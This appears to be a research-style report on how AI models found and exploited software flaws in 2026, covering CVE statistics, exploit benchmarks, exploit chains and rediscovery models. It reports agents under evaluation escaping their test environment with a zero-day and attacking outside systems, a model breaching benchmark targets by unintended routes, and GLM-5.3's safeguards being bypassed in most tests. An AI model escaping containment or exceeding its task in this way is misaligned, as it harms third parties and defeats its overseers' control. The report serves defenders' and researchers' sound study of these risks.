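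### Candidates, confirmed flaws and published records

The same search can produce very different numbers, depending on the stage at which somebody counts.

| Search | Candidates or reports | Confirmed flaws | Published records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview in more than 1,000 open-source projects, to 22 May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,587 of 1,752 assessed | 65 public advisories for high or critical flaws |
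| Opus 4.6 in Firefox, fixes in version 148 | 112 | 22 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview in Firefox 150 | Not given | 271 | 3, which also cover 45 other bugs |
| GPT-6 Cyber in Firefox | Not given | 81 | Unclear |

The confirmed flaws total 1,961. This undercounts what AI as a whole has found, because it excludes flaws in the Linux kernel, flaws found by Big Sleep, flaws in the partners' own software, and everything that nobody has assessed. Adding up candidates instead of confirmed flaws could give a far higher figure, in the "tens of thousands".

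The column of published records is the least informative. Mozilla used to group the memory errors that its own staff found, so 316 bugs in Firefox 150 appeared under three CVE records. It now publishes a separate record for each one (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). Firefox 159, released on 27 October, has 167 records, according to *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* on the Turkish technology site Tamindir. Firefox 159 probably fixed fewer flaws than Firefox 150, although the records alone suggest that it fixed many more.

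Of those 167 records, 41 credit OpenAI, and all 41 are rated high. They may be among the 81 that OpenAI announced nine days later, but Mozilla and OpenAI had not explained the scope of their work together.

### The rise in public records in 2026

Company announcements cover only the projects the companies chose. In November 2026, Lbath and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland looked for effects across software as a whole.

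In the first of their study's two parts, they rated AI systems' demonstrated ability to find flaws, prove them, fix them and check the fixes. Each rating recorded how much of the work a person still did, how often the results held up, who could use the system and how strong the evidence was. AI agents collected and scored evidence from more than 53,000 sources, and two of the researchers reviewed the outcome. At first the researchers agreed with the agents on only 10 of 16 ratings. They then clarified their rules and had the agents score everything again. In the final review, they agreed with the agents on the level of autonomy for 107 of the 119 dated results they kept.

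The second part compares common predictions about AI with public data, including 304,028 CVE records published since 2018. The CVE catalogue gained 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, or 2.3 times as many. Monthly additions also rose during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October.

The share of records with a high or critical score rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026. A change in which organisations issue records doesn't explain the increase. If the mix of issuers were the same in every period as in 2025, the share would be 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in July to October 2026. This adjusted share was already rising by about four points a year before it rose by eleven in 2026.

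### How much of the rise comes from AI?

In 2025, 268 records named an AI system as the finder, compared with 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. Such records made up between 2.4% and 2.8% of the total in each quarter of 2026. Even if none of the 2,290 would have existed without AI, they would account for less than 5% of the increase in records.

The true share is almost certainly higher, because more than half of the 2026 records list no finder, and a researcher who used an AI agent may list only their own name. Lbath and colleagues therefore treat the 2,290 as a lower bound, but nobody can calculate an upper bound from the same records.

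They also offer indirect evidence that AI is helping to find flaws. Companies and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier, while from 2019 to 2025 the number was never more than 1.3 times the previous year's. Third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, issued only 1.6 times as many. Software makers already had access to their own code, so Lbath and colleagues suspect that AI has helped them search it. But some of the increase may come from changes like Mozilla's, because a maker that stops grouping its bugs will issue many more records even if it finds nothing new.

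But changes in record-keeping probably can't explain the whole rise. The increase affected every class of vulnerability and about two thirds of the largest issuers, although six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) contributed two thirds of it. The number of people and organisations credited with finding flaws also grew, from 3,987 to 10,326, and 70% of the credits in 2026 went to first-time finders. One would expect this if AI let inexperienced people find flaws, but the credits don't show which finders used it.

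The catalogue misses other findings. Makers don't have to create a record for a flaw they discover themselves, and Mozilla notes that some browser makers never do. The gap is probably even larger for cloud services. When a company fixes a flaw on its own servers, its customers have nothing to install, and it often publishes no record. Many of Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs may never appear in the catalogue. The count can therefore understate what AI has found, even as new record-keeping inflates it.

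### Are the reports any good?

In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, found most of the AI-written reports he received invalid, which contributed to curl's low share of valid reports that year. By October 2026, Lbath and colleagues note, he was describing a high volume of high-quality reports. Mozilla noticed a similar change within a few months. Its early experiments with models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 had raised too many false alarms because the models only read the code. Newer agents could also test whether a suspected flaw was real.

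Published confirmation rates for the best systems would now satisfy most maintainers. In May 2026, a security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. But developers with poor results have little reason to publish them, and anyone can send curl a report without checking it first. Stenberg's change of mind is useful evidence because he has no AI product to sell and sees unsolicited reports, although he described what he saw and did not measure a rate.

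Confirmation rates also depend on the kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because a tool called a sanitizer can verify them automatically. No such tool can recognise a broken permission rule, which helps explain the many false reports that Bajaj and colleagues received about web applications.

A valid report may describe a minor flaw. Stenberg says the valid reports he sees are mostly of low or medium severity, while Anthropic reports thousands of high and critical findings. Both can be right, because curl is a single program that specialists have examined for years, whereas Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects. Anthropic's own reviewers also lowered the severity ratings of nearly a third of the real flaws. There is also no sign in the wider records that AI finds more serious flaws than people do. In 2026, records that named an AI finder had a high or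 critical score about as often as other records from the same issuers.

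## Can AI turn these flaws into working attacks on hardened software?

Mozilla can rate a flaw high-severity before anyone has built an exploit for it. The danger of a batch of flaws therefore also depends on how often AI can exploit them despite the software's defences.

### The defences around a flaw

An oversized record can crash Tallybook, the fictional database engine, but to take control, an attacker has to overwrite something useful with the right value and then do something harmful from inside the program. Modern systems make this difficult in several ways:

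- A stack canary is a secret value that a program places beside sensitive data and checks before relying on that data. An overflow that runs through the canary changes it, and the program stops.
- Memory layout randomisation moves a program's code and data to new addresses each time it starts. An attacker may be able to redirect the program but doesn't know where to send it.
- With memory tagging, the processor labels each block of memory and each pointer (a stored address) that leads to it. If the labels differ, the processor stops the program. Arm processors have 16 labels, so a stray access has roughly a one-in-16 chance of getting through.
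- Some browsers have more than one sandbox. Besides the one around the process that handles a web page, V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge, has its own around the memory that holds the page's objects.

These defences are why attackers need exploit chains. For example, an attacker who can use one flaw to write to the Linux kernel's memory doesn't know where to write, because the layout is random. A second flaw that lets them read the kernel's memory can reveal the layout. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen examples of Mythos Preview combining two, three or four flaws to gain full control of a Linux machine with all its defences on, starting from an ordinary account.

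Attacks on phones can need longer chains of flaws. DarkSword, a toolkit that attackers had used against iPhones since November 2025, combined six flaws, according to Help Net Security's *DarkSword* (2026). Three were in the browser engine, two in the kernel and one in the component that links apps to shared code. The attack began when the victim's browser loaded a compromised web page. Apple fixed the flaws in four rounds of updates between July 2025 and February 2026.

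Hypervisors, which keep customers' virtual machines apart on shared cloud servers, are also difficult targets. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one that let a virtual machine write to the host's memory. An attacker could easily have used the flaw to crash the host, but the model couldn't build a working exploit.

These defences aren't always present, however. Mythos Preview also found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on many servers. The flaw let a stranger on the internet take full control of a machine that shared files through a service called NFS. FreeBSD didn't randomise its kernel's layout, and its compiler had left the canary out of the function with the flaw, so the attack needed only one flaw. Carlini and colleagues write that, from reading the code, they might have expected a canary to stop the attack.

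They also expect AI to weaken any defence that mainly makes an attacker's work tedious, because models do such work quickly. They think hard barriers such as randomisation will hold up better. But an attacker can use another flaw to get past randomisation, and AI is making flaws easier to find. A large batch of flaws could therefore be more useful to an attacker than the same flaws would be separately, because any one of them might complete an attack that needs several.

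### Long odds and cheap retries

Suppose an attack on a browser has three stages and an AI agent completes each one 20% of the time. Its chance of completing all three in a single try is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%, so it would need 125 tries on average.

An agent that can keep each finished stage and move on to the next does far better, needing an average of five tries per stage, or about 15 for the whole chain. Requiring a chain therefore protects software much better against an attacker who must succeed in one go than against one who can practise on a copy.

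Retries also raise the odds that a single exploit will succeed. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.88²⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because the same model brings the same weaknesses to the same flaw each time. Imagine a model that always succeeds on 12% of flaws and never on the others. Its average success rate is also 12%, but 20 attempts at a randomly chosen flaw still have a 12% chance of producing an exploit.

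*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports results for V8 that lie between these extremes. Mythos Preview had three runs at each of 41 flaws. It failed all three on 23 flaws and succeeded in a median of two on the other 18. If every run had been equally likely to succeed, it would have failed all three on only about 11 to 19 flaws, depending on the exact number of successful runs.

Attackers also have fewer retries against a live target, since a failed exploit can crash the program and alert its owner. They can practise elsewhere, but may get only one attempt on the target itself. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a V8 flaw for which the public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time, using a plan that Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed and dismissed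 as too complex.

### Tests with the defences on and off

The published success rates come from tests with very different conditions. Anthropic ran Firefox 147's JavaScript engine on its own, outside the browser's sandbox, and tested its models on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and lets researchers switch individual defences on or off. Lee and Brumley kept V8's usual defences on. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures only whether a model can trigger a flaw in V8, Firefox's engine or the Linux kernel.

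| Test | What the AI received | Defences | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Firefox test | Flaws that Opus 4.6 had found | No browser sandbox | A working exploit against the engine alone | Mythos Preview, 181 successful attempts |
| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggers it | Off in the main test | Running unauthorised code | Mythos Preview, 157 flaws (17%) |
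| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, each with its fix | On, including V8's own sandbox | Running code in V8's process | Mythos Preview, 18 flaws (44%) |
| SEC-bench Pro | 344 known flaws | Not a test of defences; the builds have error detectors | Triggering the flaw | GPT-5.5, 58% of flaws |

In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. The research group Epoch AI, which reviewed about fifteen cyber benchmarks, also judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. But many of Mythos Preview's 181 successful attempts almost certainly exploit the same flaws, since Opus 4.6 had found only 22 vulnerabilities in all of Firefox.

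Models succeed much less often when they have to find the flaw themselves. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause. The model took control of what the program did next on ten fully patched targets, or about one entry point in 700. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, never did.

ExploitGym gave each model two hours per flaw. With the defences off, Mythos Preview exploited about 21% of the flaws in ordinary programs, 21% of those in V8 and 6% of those in the kernel. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed 14%, 15% and 11%. When Wang and colleagues switched on the standard defences, success fell substantially, but not to zero. The companies had turned off the models' refusals, so an ordinary customer wouldn't have got the same results.

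Mythos Preview also broke into another 69 ExploitGym targets without using the flaw it was supposed to exploit. Wang and colleagues rightly left these out of its score, which was meant to measure skill at exploiting a given flaw. These break-ins still matter to defenders because they suggest that fixing one known flaw may not keep an agent out for long.

ExploitBench records each stage of an attack, which shows where models get stuck. Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the 41 flaws and used 35 of them to gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox. It escaped the sandbox with 21 and ran its own code with 18. Opus 4.7, a public model, triggered 24 flaws and gained some control with 12, but never escaped the sandbox in the main test. Of the eight public models, only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, and it did so on one flaw, using OpenAI's own agent software.

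In May 2026, one extra layer of defence stopped nearly every publicly available model, even though the models had the fix for each flaw as a guide. Mythos Preview's 18 successes weren't complete attacks. Cheng and colleagues compare the highest level on ExploitBench to taking over one browser tab. An attacker would still have to escape the browser's main sandbox to reach the rest of the computer.

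SEC-bench Pro's success rate is higher, at 58%, partly because it only requires triggering a flaw, which is the first step in exploiting it. The open-weight model GLM-5 triggered just 13 of the 344 flaws. While building and running the benchmark, Lee and colleagues also came across a new way to escape V8's sandbox, for which Google paid a $20,000 bounty.

### How close open-weight models have come

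Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The earlier GLM 5.1 had exploited none of the 41 flaws in Lee and Brumley's test in May. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

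The two models' rates can be compared with each other but probably not with the results from May. More than a fifth of Mythos Preview's runs succeeded then, which suggests that Anthropic used different settings in September. The totals also don't show how the successes were distributed. If Anthropic made ten attempts at each flaw, GLM-5.3's 50 successes could mean that it exploited five flaws on every attempt, or all 41 about once each. Someone with a single flaw and plenty of computing time would be much more likely to succeed in the second case.

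Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, 78.0%. These scores may be so much higher than Anthropic's success rates because ExploitBench also records partial progress. The gap between the two models' scores suggests that the best restricted models had moved ahead again by the time GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview.

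Government tests had found a wide gap between open-weight and closed models only a month earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. It failed to use any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while leading closed models with their safeguards off succeeded with an average of 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Across a wider set of cyber tests, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind.

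Benchmarks of known flaws can overstate the ability of a model that saw the answers in training. But GLM-5.3 has also exploited new flaws. In a session with Anthropic's researchers, it found several in one browser's JavaScript engine and chained them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. This is stronger evidence of danger than the 12%, because the model found the flaws as well as exploiting them, and the attack reached beyond the browser.

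### What exploit prices show

Before AI could turn flaws into working attacks, prices gave a rough idea of how hard the work was. In 2024, Crowdfense, a company that buys zero-day exploits, offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, up to $5 million for Android, $3.5 million for Safari and $3 million for Chrome. Pesoli and colleagues stress that these sums bought exclusive, working capability, not just a bug. Buyers also pay for secrecy and reliability, so the price isn't a direct measure of labour. But people in the industry attributed rising prices to how complex and time-consuming exploitation had become, which fits the need for longer exploit chains.

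Those offers predate Mythos Preview, so they can't show whether AI has made chains cheaper. The closest figures from 2026 are bounties. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a given V8 flaw, even if the flaw is already public. This bounty is a tiny fraction of Crowdfense's offer for Chrome because it covers only one stage of an attack, doesn't buy secrecy, and may go to a researcher who didn't have to find the flaw.

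Mythos Preview can do this cheaper part of the work for less than the bounty. Its runs on ExploitBench cost about $204 each, so three runs on each of the 41 flaws came to about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. These figures leave out staff time, the search for a new flaw and the rest of the chain, so they don't show that an iPhone chain now costs a few thousand dollars. If AI makes complete chains cheap, brokers should eventually lower their offers, unless demand grows just as fast.

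### What people still contribute

*Claude + Humans vs nginx*, by the security company Calif, describes how three researchers developed exploits for a flaw Claude had found in nginx, a widely used web server. They worked in separate sessions with the model and compared notes. The flaw could let a stranger read or write files outside the folder they were allowed to use. It affected only servers with an optional module and certain settings, so relatively few were exposed.

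Claude's first exploit could write a file of the attacker's choosing, which was the most powerful result available. It worked on the researchers' test server but needed settings that few real servers would have. The researchers suggested a less powerful attack that would only copy an existing file. Two of them asked Claude about this in separate sessions. Claude said it was impossible in one session and produced a working exploit on the first try in the other. Later, a researcher questioned whether the original attack needed all of its unusual settings, and Claude found a version that needed fewer.

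Claude also made mistakes that people had to catch. A draft of the account stated that the second exploit never crashed the server, but a test the researchers then requested found crashes in two of 16 possible memory arrangements. Calif concludes that people chose which obstacle to attack and the model did the detailed work. The researchers think Claude may have ignored real-world conditions because nobody had told it they mattered. If so, attackers could make up for much of the missing judgement with better instructions.

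AI needed less human help in other cases from 2026. Mythos Preview exploited the FreeBSD flaw without guidance after the initial request, whereas an outside company had needed to guide Opus 4.6 to exploit it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find remote code execution flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. A smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a Chrome exploit from two known flaws in eight hours for $20.40, with only 20 minutes of a person's attention.

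Lbath and colleagues describe an incident in which AI agents carried out attacks that nobody had asked for. The agents, which OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026, used a zero-day to leave their test environment and then attacked several systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

People chose to report these successes, so they don't show how often an unaided agent fails. But the examples include the parts of the work that used to take the most specialised skill. Calif's researchers mostly added knowledge of how people set up real servers, which is far more common than the ability to write a browser exploit.

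### How far AI has got with each kind of target

AI has made the most progress with web applications and the least with phones.

1. Web applications often need no memory exploit at all, and randomisation and canaries do nothing about a missing permission check. Agents such as XBOW have already shown hundreds of real flaws in live sites, although many were minor.
2. Server components come next. The FreeBSD exploit gave full control over the internet with a single flaw and no human help. Results vary with the way people use the software, as with nginx's optional module or a 2026 Java flaw whose danger depended on each application.
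3. Kernels have fallen mainly to attackers who already have some access to the machine. GPT-6 Cyber's 948 exploits for Linux kernel flaws suggest that the number of exploits is no longer the main limit. Attacking a kernel from outside is harder. Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that a remote attacker could trigger, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them.
4. Browsers might seem easier than kernels, since Mythos Preview did better on V8 than on the kernel in ExploitGym. But taking over the engine is only the first stage of an attack on a browser. Mythos Preview has been part of a complete chain, in which visiting a web page let the attacker write to the operating system's kernel. Anthropic's researchers worked with the model on the later stages.
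5. Phones combine a browser's defences with a tightly restricted operating system, and some newer ones add memory tagging, which neither ExploitGym nor ExploitBench lists among its defences. Mythos Preview found firmware flaws that let Anthropic's researchers take full control of smartphones. Carlini and colleagues don't describe a remote attack on a phone like DarkSword, however, and none of the four benchmarks tests for one. Hypervisors belong near this end of the ranking too, given Mythos Preview's failure to exploit the one flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe.

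## How many flaws are left, and do different finders hit the same ones?

How long AI can keep adding to a batch depends on how many flaws are still hidden in widely used software, which nobody can count directly. If few remain, searchers will often find the same ones and eventually run out. With a great many left, the search could go on for decades with little overlap, and one party could keep a stockpile secret for years.

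Suppose that other people will find 50 flaws in a program this year and that every hidden flaw is equally likely to be among them. If the program has 500 hidden flaws, there is a 10% chance that someone else will find the one you are keeping secret. If it has 5,000, the chance is 1%.

### Sparse or plentiful?

Bruce Schneier wrote in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2014) that the value of fixing a flaw depends on how many others exist. He was writing during a debate about whether US intelligence agencies should disclose the flaws they find. If flaws are sparse, every fix makes software safer and may stop an attacker who already knows about the flaw. If they are plentiful, attackers and defenders mostly find different ones, and a fix barely delays the next attack. Schneier thought they were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others, so a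 person who finds one should expect others to find it too. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other.

The security researcher Dan Geer addressed the question later that year, in a passage quoted on the mailing list Dailydave. He wrote that removing one flaw is a real improvement if there are six, but has "no detectable value" if there are six thousand. Geer believed flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them.

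Errata Security's *vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argues for a third view, that flaws are sparse in programs people have searched hard, such as OpenSSL and Chrome, but the world has an enormous amount of other code, which changes quickly. If so, researchers could secure any program they chose without making software in general much safer. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) goes further, arguing partly from computing theory that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws. Even if that is true, the remaining flaws may be so hard to find that they are of little use to an attacker.

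Evidence from before AI is mixed. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for signs that searching was using up the supply. He started from a standard model in which the number of flaws found per year is proportional to the number still hidden:

finds per year = N × b × e^(−bt)

Here N is the number of flaws at release, b is the rate at which people find each one, and t is the time since release in years. Rescorla studied individual releases so that flaws in newer code wouldn't mask a decline in the rate of discovery. He could not rule out, from his data, that the rate stays constant over long periods. If it doesn't decline, the model puts no limit on the number of flaws, and rediscovery should be very rare.

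Ozment and Schechter, by contrast, found in 2006 that discoveries of flaws in OpenBSD had declined after years of audits, as Lbath and colleagues note. But OpenBSD still contained a flaw that Mythos Preview found in 2026, when the flaw was 27 years old. A decline in discoveries may mean only that current methods have found most of what they can.

Böhme and Falk's 2020 work on fuzzing suggests how a search could stall while many flaws remain. It describes the computing needed to find more flaws as growing exponentially. If each further flaw took twice as much computing as the one before, the tenth would take about a thousand times as much as the last one already found. A fuzzing team would give up long before it had found them all. A tool that misses different flaws could then find some of the remaining ones with little computing, which may be why GPT-6 Cyber still found high-severity flaws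 in Firefox after earlier models had searched it.

### A pool that refills

Programmers also add flaws while others remove them. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, therefore treats the hidden flaws as a pool that refills. Leaving out flaws that disappear when someone rewrites or retires old code, the model is:

dU/dt = n − r × U

The number of hidden flaws, U, stops changing when people find flaws as fast as programmers add them. If programmers add n flaws each year and the yearly discovery rate per flaw is r, this happens when U = n / r.

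If a pool of 1,000 flaws gains 100 new ones a year and the discovery rate is 0.1 a year, searchers find 100 flaws a year and the pool stays at 1,000. If AI then raises the discovery rate to 1 a year, finds jump to 1,000 a year and fall back towards 100 as the pool shrinks. The number of flaws left after t years is U = 100 + 900 × e^(−t).

| Year | Flaws found | Still hidden at the end |
|---|---|---|
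| Before AI | 100 | 1,000 |
| First year with AI | 669 | 431 |
| Second | 309 | 222 |
| Third | 177 | 145 |
| Fourth | 128 | 116 |

In this model, searchers find about 80 flaws in the first month, compared with about eight a month before. They find many at once only while they work through the flaws that earlier methods left behind. In the long run they are back to finding 100 a year, because they can't keep finding flaws faster than programmers add them. But the average flaw then stays hidden for one year instead of ten.

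The length of the transition depends on the new discovery rate. At a rate of 1 a year, the surplus of hidden flaws halves about every eight months. Lbath and colleagues sketch a scenario, based partly on what happened after fuzzing and audits were introduced, in which the surge of findings peaks and then halves every 10 to 24 months. In the simple model, those halving times would correspond to discovery rates of about 0.35 to 0.83 a year.

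The example assumes a single jump in the discovery rate. If models keep improving, each new generation could start another surge before the last one has ended. Programmers may also add flaws faster as they write more code with AI. It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* reports that the Linux kernel's source grew from 41.0 million lines at the release of version 7.3 to 41.6 million on 1 November 2026, just before the first test version of 7.4. About 455,000 of the added lines were actual code. Much of the new material was definitions for AMD graphics chips, so the number of places where flaws could occur probably grew more slowly than the line count.

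Fixes can add flaws too. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* counts 19,671 changes in the main intake period for version 7.4, up from 12,468 for version 7.0, and attributes much of the increase to AI. On 24 November 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, complained about a very large set of late changes to one of its file systems. According to LinuxStans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull* (2026), he wrote that both people and AI still add bugs when they fix things. He also said that a long-hidden bug is subtle, so its fix probably touches subtle code and can easily be wrong.

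### Is the surge passing?

In the example, finds peak just after the jump and then fall. Public records kept rising through 2026, and the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). We would expect a steady rise if the discovery rate were still growing, as models improve and more people use them to search more programs. But the rise doesn't show how many flaws are left, because finds from a small pool can also rise for a while if people search it harder each month.

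The age of the flaws is better evidence. Lbath and colleagues dated each flaw from the release that introduced it. From July to October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws aged ten years or more per month as in 2025. Most of that increase followed the rise in records of all kinds, but the share of old flaws among the dated records also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points.

If searchers were using up the old flaws, that share should eventually fall. In the worked example, before AI arrives, about 37% of hidden flaws are more than ten years old. The share falls to about 35% after one year of faster searching and 17% after three. A rising share suggests that AI is reaching old flaws that earlier tools missed, and that many of these remain. But the evidence covers only part of the world's software. Lbath and colleagues could date most Linux kernel flaws but only 2% to 3% of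 the others.

The best-known sign of a decline came from Torvalds. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm*, he passed on a report that fixes were now arriving faster than new bug reports in BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it. The report came from Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF. Torvalds called this a sign that "we may be starting to see the tide starting to turn", but thought most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point. His words were more cautious than a 9 November headline in The Register, listed by Hendrix and Faler, which said he saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked.

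LinuxStans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* points out that the announcement gave no counts. Even if Starovoitov is right, a queue of reports can shrink because people are fixing bugs faster, even if they are finding just as many. LinuxStans also suggests that BPF had a head start because one developer had been using AI to review its new code. Catching flaws in review would be a more lasting improvement than a faster search, because those flaws are never left in the code to be found later.

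Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt* reports that in May Torvalds had already described AI-found bugs as "short-term pain" with long-term benefits. In November Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, warned of a "vulnerability tsunami" within a few months. Both may be right, because Torvalds was talking about one heavily searched project, while Clinton was talking about critical infrastructure, much of which runs code that few people have examined. That would fit Errata Security's view.

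### What safer languages and proofs remove

Developers can also reduce the number of flaws without finding each one. A memory-safe language, such as Rust, doesn't let ordinary code write outside the memory it owns. If the volunteers had written Tallybook, the fictional database engine, in Rust, an oversized record might still have stopped the program but could not have overwritten the data next to it in memory. Lbath and colleagues report that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. They rate memory-safe languages as the best-supported of the 15 defences they reviewed.

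This evidence mostly concerns new code, and safer new code would do little to prevent the surge. If half of the 100 new flaws a year in the example were memory errors, and programmers stopped adding them on the day AI arrived, searchers would still find about 650 flaws in the first year instead of 669. Annual finds would later settle at 50 instead of 100. To reduce the surge itself, developers would have to replace the old code, but language models had so far translated programs of only a few thousand lines from C into safe Rust.

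A machine-checked proof can rule out a class of flaws in existing code. It shows that no input within stated limits can cause a particular failure, whereas a fuzzer only tries many inputs. In a project at Anthropic, AI wrote proofs that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries cannot crash on inputs up to a certain size. But a proof that a program can't crash doesn't rule out a missing permission check, and most of the failures people have found in verified systems were where those systems connect to unverified code.

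Deleting code is simpler. An Anthropic researcher used Claude to remove a fifth of the code that a stranger could reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a program for accessing remote machines. This also removed any flaws in that code, known or unknown.

### How often finders collide

Before AI, estimates of how often different people find the same flaw varied widely. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examined a collection of privately held zero-days and found that other people rediscovered about 5.7% of them a year. On average, nearly seven years passed between private discovery and public disclosure. At that rate, a secret flaw could remain useful for years.

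Herr, Schneier and Morris found much more overlap. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier on Security, 2017) reports that 12.57% of Chrome flaws had a second finder within 60 days. The rate for their whole dataset generally rose over eight years, reaching 19.6% in 2016. They also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. That figure relied on an outside estimate of how many flaws the National Security Agency had.

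If people kept rediscovering Chrome flaws at the 60-day rate, about 56% of the flaws would have a second finder within a year. That is probably too high, because second discoveries may cluster soon after the first, as they did with Heartbleed. But the two studies' rediscovery rates still differ widely, probably in part because many people search Chrome at the same time, while RAND's flaws came from a private collection whose owners had reason to prefer flaws that others would miss.

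We can't assume that any rate from 2017 still holds, because the chance of rediscovery depends on who is searching and what tools they use. In the refilling pool, the discovery rate also determines how long a flaw stays secret. At a rate of 0.1 a year, other searchers have about a 10% chance of finding a given flaw within a year, and at a rate of 1 they have a 63% chance. An agency that collected flaws before AI may therefore see its stockpile lose value much faster than it expected.

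Reports from 2026 suggest that different finders now often hit the same flaws in heavily searched software. In May, Torvalds wrote that AI reports had made the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", with "enormous duplication" (quoted in GamingOnLinux, 2026). Three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. The Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as public, according to Lbath and colleagues. The rule makes sense if others with the same tools will soon find the bug, because secrecy would then protect users only briefly.

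Duplicates were also common on HackerOne, where they made up 23% of XBOW's closed reports and 39% of those from the agent that came third on the US leaderboard in 2026. But a bug bounty duplicate may repeat a report that is months old, so these shares can't be converted into an annual rate. The reports were also mostly about individual organisations' websites, not widely used software.

Many of these finders use the same few models, which probably adds to the overlap. Kundu's *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports* says Torvalds attributed the kernel's duplicate reports to different people finding the same bugs with the same AI tools. A model also tends to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time it tries them, as Mythos Preview did on ExploitBench.

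The overlap is far from complete, though. Aikido found more flaws in its tests when it pooled three runs of the same model, so even a single model doesn't find the same set each time. People also give models different instructions and point them at different files. A better model can find flaws that the others can't, as GPT-6 Cyber did in Firefox. Rediscovery is therefore likely to be common for flaws that a public model can find in a popular program, and much rarer for flaws that only a restricted model can find or that are in code few people search.

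Frequent duplicate reports also suggest that today's finders are finding flaws from a fairly small set in the most popular programs, even if many more are out of their reach. If flaws were effectively unlimited and all equally easy to find, two people would almost never report the same one.

### Estimating the pool from the overlap

Two lists of flaws can give a rough estimate of how many exist. Suppose that one team finds 60 flaws in a program and another, working separately on the same version, finds 50. Six are on both lists. The first team therefore found 12% of the second team's flaws. If it also found 12% of all the flaws in the program, the total is 60 / 0.12 = 500. In general:

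total ≈ first list × second list / number on both

The two teams found 104 different flaws between them, so about 396 would still be hidden. The estimated total is very uncertain because the teams had so few flaws in common. If they had happened to share three flaws instead of six, the estimate would be 1,000, and if they had shared ten, it would be 300.

The calculation also assumes that the teams' finds are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Rescorla makes similar assumptions when he uses the share of flaws found as an upper limit on the chance of rediscovery, reasoning that different researchers examine different parts of a program. That is less plausible when the teams use the same model. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and the model can find only 100 of them. If one team finds 60 of those and the other finds 50, about 30 will be the same, and the formula will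 give a total of 100, leaving out the 900 that the model can't find.

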